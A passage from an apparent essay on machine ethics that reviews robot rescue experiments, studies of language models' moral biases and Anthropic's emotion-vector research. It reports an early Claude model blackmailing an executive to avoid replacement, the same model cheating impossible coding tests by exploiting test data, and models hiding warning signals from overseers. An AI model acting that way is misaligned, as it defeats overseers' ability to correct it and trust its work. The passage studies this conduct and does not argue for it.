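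Researchers also had no agreed standard for testing these machines. They can compare a machine with ordinary people, with experts or with the law. But a majority can be wrong, as it was about slavery, experts disagree, and the law does not cover most everyday wrongs, such as lying to a friend. Tolmeijer and colleagues list Winfield's robots as tested against laws, but the only laws involved seem to be Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

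Direct comparisons of these programs with people are rare. One program, SIROCCO, retrieved past cases and professional rules relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. It did this well, but not as well as an ethics review board given the same task. Its designer, Bruce McLaren, did not want it to make decisions, because he thought ethical problems were too poorly defined. The comparison therefore tested only how well it found relevant considerations, which Jeremy's users had to do themselves.

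Tolmeijer and colleagues caution against exaggerating these difficulties. Real dilemmas are rare, and in many fields experts and the public largely agree on what to do. If designers restrict a machine to routine decisions, they can test it against that agreement. This is sensible advice for building a useful machine, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for the replacement claim. Where everyone already agrees, people's feelings usually lead them to the agreed answer, and a machine can only match them.

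### Small worlds with hand-set values

The experiments have one advantage over real life because everyone knows that a robot in the hole is a failure. The 14 failed runs are therefore clear evidence of a flaw in the procedure. Nobody could have found that flaw by analysing expected utility on paper, where a choice between two equally good rescues looks harmless. The small worlds invented by Stenseke and Balkenius, and by Kanwal and colleagues, were informative in a similar way.

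The designers also decided what was good and bad in these worlds, so a machine's success there is not evidence that it would have found the right values on its own. Most people would probably have rescued one of the two robots without hesitating, but nobody tested people on the robot's task.

Even the simplest rescue depends on facts the designers fixed in advance. The engine assumed that anyone heading for the hole would continue in a straight line at the same speed. This suited the experiment, because the robots in danger could not detect the hole. A real pedestrian may look up and stop. If she has a probability p of stopping in time, the expected danger of leaving her alone is 10 × (1 − p), and the danger of colliding with her is still 4, so the robot should stay out of her way if p is above 0.6. Someone walking beside her could often tell whether she had seen the hole, but the robot would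 knock into her every time because it had no way to represent p.

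## Language models: moral verdicts and emotion-like signals

Winfield's robot could not allow for a pedestrian who looks up and stops, because nobody had programmed that possibility. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have fewer such gaps because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of people noticing holes in the pavement, keeping secrets and quarrelling with their brothers. Mara could describe her dilemma to a chatbot in ordinary words and get advice in seconds, without preparing any figures.

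### How a language model arrives at advice

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a text. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) explains that this leads models to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. In the second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. A common method is to have people rate its replies and then adjust the model to produce more replies like the ones they rated highly.

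Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and fine-tuning often rewards replies that people like, so neither stage optimises welfare. Jeremy contained a formula for total pleasure, but a language model has no such formula that anyone could inspect or correct. If most people who write about confidences advise keeping them, a model will probably give Mara the same advice, whether telling is worth −2 or +4.

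A language model can write out Mara's sum if she supplies the figures. It can also make up its own figures, but these depend on what it has learned from human writing and from people's ratings. So although it could do the arithmetic, it is not the calculator described in step 4 of the argument. It matters to the argument mainly because it is the machine people ask for moral advice.

### A stronger preference for doing nothing

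Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people in four studies. In the first, a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set harms and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

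The models were more altruistic than people in the dilemmas about self-interest. This brings them closer to the utilitarian answer, but altruism is easy for a model because it doesn't have to make the sacrifice itself. Cheung and colleagues also caution that the altruism may come from fine-tuning for helpfulness rather than from moral reasoning.

In the other 13 dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did (a stronger omission bias), whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A utilitarian would act whenever acting did more good, and a strict rule-follower would act whenever the rules required it, so the models were not consistently applying either theory.

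The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased toward answering "no" however the researchers phrased the question. If Mara asked such a model "Should I tell Tom's sister?", it might say no, and if she asked "Should I keep quiet?", it might say no again. People did not have this bias, and according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, neither did GPT-4o. The preprint gives the number of people as 490 rather than 474.

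Omission bias has some philosophical support, since many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But no moral theory supports the bias towards "no", because none makes the right act depend on how someone phrases the question. This bias also makes answers inconsistent, and consistency is the quality that Giubilini and Savulescu most wanted in an artificial adviser. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, such as whether to spend an evening with a partner or with friends.

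The fourth study suggests that the models picked up these habits from chatbot training rather than from human writing. Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been through pretraining, a chatbot, and Centaur, which had learned from data on psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong versions of the two biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. Perhaps people rate cautious replies more highly than replies that urge somebody to do something drastic. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other companies' chatbots may have acquired their biases differently.

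### Asking about the same choice twice

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model has to say whether the driver should ask the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model has to say whether the driver should intervene. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

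A model answering at random would favour the same outcome in both versions half of the time. The eight models in the main test did so in 64% of pairs on average, ranging from 44% for the small model Gemma-3-12B to 84% for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Lee and colleagues tested separately, did so in 82%. It said "no" twice in 17.9% of pairs and "yes" twice in only 0.5%. Grok 4.3 was consistent in 73% of pairs, and its inconsistent answers slightly favoured acting.

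These figures give a minimum for how often the models are wrong by utilitarian standards, without anyone having to settle the moral questions. In each inconsistent pair, one of the two answers leads to the worse outcome for the deer, whichever outcome that is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inconsistent in about 18% of pairs, so at least about 9% of its answers were wrong.

That reasoning assumes that intervening does no harm in itself. Suppose killing the deer is better by 2 units, but giving the friend any instruction causes a quarrel that does 3 units of harm. Asking the friend to kill the deer is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, and stopping the friend is worth −2 − 3 = −5, so "no" is the right answer both times. Some of what Lee and colleagues count as bias may therefore be reasonable, though probably not much of it in scenarios where lives are at stake.

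The scenarios were also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as a follower of each of five moral theories, and kept only those scenarios in which at least two followers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" twice in 30% of the remaining scenarios, compared with about 17% in a random sample of all the scenarios.

Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of making the eight models think before giving a final answer.

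| Instruction | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions | Same outcome favoured in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

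Thinking step by step more than halved the omission bias, but much of the improvement came from errors changing direction. The share of inconsistent pairs fell only from about 36% to 28%. The two instructions that asked for the answer first made the models less consistent than no thinking at all. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has written "no", it produces reasons for it. Haidt's participants similarly condemned the brother and sister first and looked for harms afterwards.

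### Models that reason before answering

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, without being asked. If this reasoning resembled Greene's manual mode, it might make them more utilitarian. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, approved of diverting the trolley and of pushing the man more often than GPT-4o did, which does not reason this way.

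Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four models. He worded each question four ways, for example by describing the case in full, or by asking whether the act was "morally permissible" instead of the original "Should I?". The table shows the lowest and highest approval rates across the four wordings, with 100 answers to each.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Approved of diverting the trolley | Approved of pushing the man |
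|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14% to 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 88% to 100% | 0% to 92% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 2% to 71% |
| o3 | Yes | 86% to 97% | 5% to 43% |

In the switch case, GPT-4o's low approval rate came from refusals and evasive answers, which almost disappeared when the question described the case. All four models then approved of diverting the trolley nearly every time, so reasoning made little difference. In the footbridge case, the two reasoning models approved more often when they had a full description, but GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, approved most often.

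Some of this variation is defensible. Someone might think it permissible to push the man and still not advise a friend to do it, which could explain why GPT-4o-mini approved in 92% of its answers about permissibility but hardly ever when the question was "Should I?". That distinction doesn't explain why describing the switch case raised GPT-4o's approval rate from 14% to 100%, since the question was still "Should I?". GPT-4o's approval rate on the original wording also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around it.

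Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

More recent models seem steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it on. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on both for at least nine of them. The verdict differed between the two reasoning settings in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and in up to 9% for Qwen.

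Reasoning made more difference in the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. The increase may be due to chance, because Madur made many comparisons and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for that. Reasoning also seemed to make some models more impartial. DeepSeek's verdict depended on details such as a person's nationality, religion or age in three of ten cases without reasoning and in one with it.

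The models often reasoned very little. Madur used light reasoning settings, and Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens (the words or parts of words that models process), while Qwen's averaged 2,639. A model can hardly list the people affected in 33 tokens, let alone weigh their interests. The small effect on Claude is therefore weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do.

The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and with reasoning on, this label changed more often than the verdict. For Claude, the label changed in 9% of scenarios and the verdict in 1%. If a model reached its verdicts by applying a theory, changing the theory should sometimes change the verdict. Different theories agree about most cases, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that the named theory produced the verdict.

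All five models approved of diverting the trolley in the standard switch case and called their reasoning utilitarian. As Madur points out, the case and its usual answer were almost certainly in their pretraining data. The models could therefore have repeated that answer without doing any moral calculation. Lee and colleagues took their scenarios from the existing MoralChoice collection but had a language model rewrite each one as a pair, so memorised answers would probably help less there.

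### How researchers found emotion vectors

Tests of a model's moral verdicts do not reveal what happens inside it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal signals that correspond to emotions (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. They call the signals "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with that emotion would, because of an internal representation of it.

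As a language model processes text, each word produces a long list of numbers, called the model's activity, at each layer. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate" and "guilty", and had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over the relevant stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text, since those probably had nothing to do with emotion. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that represents one emotion concept.

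Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, which averaged 5 and 3 in stories about desperation and 4 and 1 across all the stories. The "desperate" vector would be the difference, (1, 2). Researchers can measure how far the model's activity extends in this direction as it reads a new text. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of the vector, such as (2, 4), to its activity while it runs.

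To test whether the vectors responded only to emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. In another, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The user was equally cheerful at 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose, so the signal reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

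A signal that increases with the dose is interesting because people's sympathy often fails to increase with the number of victims. But to approximate expected harm, the signal would have to stay near zero across the range of safe doses and then rise in proportion to the risk of serious injury. The Tylenol messages also concern a danger to only one person, and a signal could track that danger closely yet be no stronger for eight people than for one. Sofroniew and colleagues were testing whether the vectors respond to meaning, not whether the signals approximate expected utility.

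### Changing what the model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect choices. They had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

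The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one with "blissful" would raise its chance of being chosen to about 77%, while steering it with "hostile" would lower that chance to about 15%. Of the 35 vectors tested, those most strongly correlated with preference also had the largest effects.

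The activities and their consequences were the same with and without steering, so a change in the signal was enough to change the preference. A donor's mood had a similar influence in Sabato and Kogut's experiment. But steering at this strength did not overturn the largest differences between the model's preferences. If "blissful" raised the score for defrauding elderly people by the average amount, that score would reach only 795, still far below the score for formatting tables.

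### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes two tests of misconduct. In one, a blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It reads company emails showing that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does.

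The "desperate" vector became very active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail. Adding more of this vector increased blackmail, and adding "calm" reduced it. Moderate amounts of "angry" also increased blackmail, but with large amounts the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail too, so nervousness seems to have restrained the model in this test, much as anticipated guilt restrains Mara.

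In the coding test, the model was asked to write programs to requirements that no legitimate solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method could. A program could still pass by exploiting a pattern in the test data, though it would fail on other data. The "desperate" vector grew more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had worked. As before, the model cheated more when the researchers added the "desperate" vector and less when they added "calm".

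When the researchers weakened "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased by just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes orderly and showed no trace of emotion. In Frank's theory, blushes help people to trust each other, but a user who reads only what the model writes may see no comparable sign.

Unlike users, developers can measure the vector directly. Anthropic suggests using such measurements as an early warning of misconduct. It also cautions that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the signals. For the early warning to be useful, the signal would have to be much more common before misconduct than at other times. Suppose misconduct occurs in one task in 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those tasks and in 5% of the others. It would sound in about 51 of every 1,000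 tasks, and only about one of those would involve misconduct.

### Replications and doubts about the labels

Other researchers have found similar vectors in models that anyone can download. The main difference among Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate the emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two much smaller models from other developers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how emotion representations are arranged in three more models and uses the arrangement to estimate how certain a model's classification of an emotion is.

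So the vectors are not unique to Claude, but this arrangement is the least surprising part of the study. Sofroniew and colleagues expected much simpler language software to show something similar, because words for similar emotions occur in similar sentences. The vectors' effects on behaviour matter more for moral decisions and need separate replication. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for example, applies the original procedure to the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B but leaves out the steering experiments.

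Critics have also questioned whether "emotion" is the right word. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's signals with what is known about emotion in living things. Claude has one consistent representation for each emotion, whereas in people the same emotion can go with different patterns of brain activity. Fear also reorganises a person's attention, motivation and speed of decisions, while Claude's signals changed its output without reorganising the rest of its processing. Claude's signals also do not seem to last, since an emotion vector follows whatever the current passage is about, whereas Arkin's guilt variable keeps its value throughout a mission. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent her grief and may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends.

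The method adds to this worry because the researchers began with a list of human emotion words. They were bound to find directions that corresponded to those words, whether or not the words describe how the model organises its own processing. The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it might be more accurate to call it a signal that time or options are running out, which need not involve emotion. Researchers could test this by extracting a vector from stories in which calm people work to tight deadlines. If adding that vector increased cheating just as much, "desperate" would be a misleading name.

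Mislabeling one of these signals matters because people use the labels to predict what the model will do. These predictions have been quite accurate so far. Someone who knew only the labels would have correctly guessed that desperation makes cheating more likely, that calm makes it less likely, and that great anger leads to self-defeating revenge. The labels could still mislead in other situations. A person who is calm after taking an overdose still needs urgent help, and a "calm" model is not necessarily careful.

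The signals fit the functional definition of emotion used here fairly well, as an appraisal of a situation together with a push to act. The dose test demonstrates the appraisal, and the steering experiments demonstrate the push. Whether the signals include moral emotions is less clear. The "guilty" vector was active when a user confessed to forgetting a birthday, but the guilt was the user's. The example closest to moral anger came when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more, and the "angry" vector became active as Claude identified the harm in its reasoning.

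### Useful summaries or inherited habits

On one reading of these results, the signals are useful shortcuts of the kind Simon and Borotschnig thought any limited system would need. A language model has to consider many details at once, and a single signal for danger could make the important ones available to everything it does next. The rising "desperate" signal in the coding test was accurate, because the model's approach was failing. A programmer in the same position should notice this and try something else, or tell her employer that the task was impossible.

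The other reading is that models have inherited human habits that distort their choices. According to Anthropic, the vectors come from pretraining, although post-training changes how active they are. Desperate people in novels and news reports lie, cheat and threaten others, and a model that has learned to predict such stories may do the same when its own situation resembles theirs. A utilitarian would see no benefit in the early version of Claude using blackmail, unless keeping Alex in service was good for somebody. An old experiment also fits this reading. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models approved of impersonal harms in Greene's dilemmas more readily than personal ones, as people do, although the models had no muscles and had never been punished for pushing anyone.

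The steering experiments cannot show which of the two readings is correct. Adding "desperate" to a model's activity shows that the signal affects the model's choices, but not whether it normally improves them. To find out, researchers would have to remove the signals and test whether the model's decisions got better or worse across a representative sample of tasks, most of which would offer no opportunity for blackmail.

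The two readings are also compatible, because a signal can accurately reflect a situation and still push the model towards the wrong act. This seems to be what happened in the coding test, where the model correctly registered that it was failing and then cheated. One remedy may be to keep the signal but change what it leads to, for example by training the model to report that a task is impossible. Anthropic suggests something similar, teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, but that would weaken the signal itself as well as its push towards cheating.

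Training after pretraining also seems to distort models' moral verdicts. The version of Llama that had only been through pretraining did not show the biases towards inaction and towards "no", so removing everything a model had learned about emotion from novels might not remove them. If these biases come from people's ratings, human reactions affect models through both the text they learn from and the replies people prefer, and a company that wanted a pure calculator would have to deal with both.

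Researchers could test whether the signals approximate expected utility by giving a model pairs of situations with the same expected harm, such as a chemical leak that is certain to injure one person and another that has a 10% chance of injuring ten. If "afraid" approximated expected harm, it would be about equally active in both cases, and twice as active if the number of people at risk doubled. Researchers could also give the model Mara's dilemma and lower only the chance that Tom finds out, from 0.3 to 0.1. If the model's "guilty" signal became weaker, it would be responding to a probability that Mara's own guilt probably ignores.
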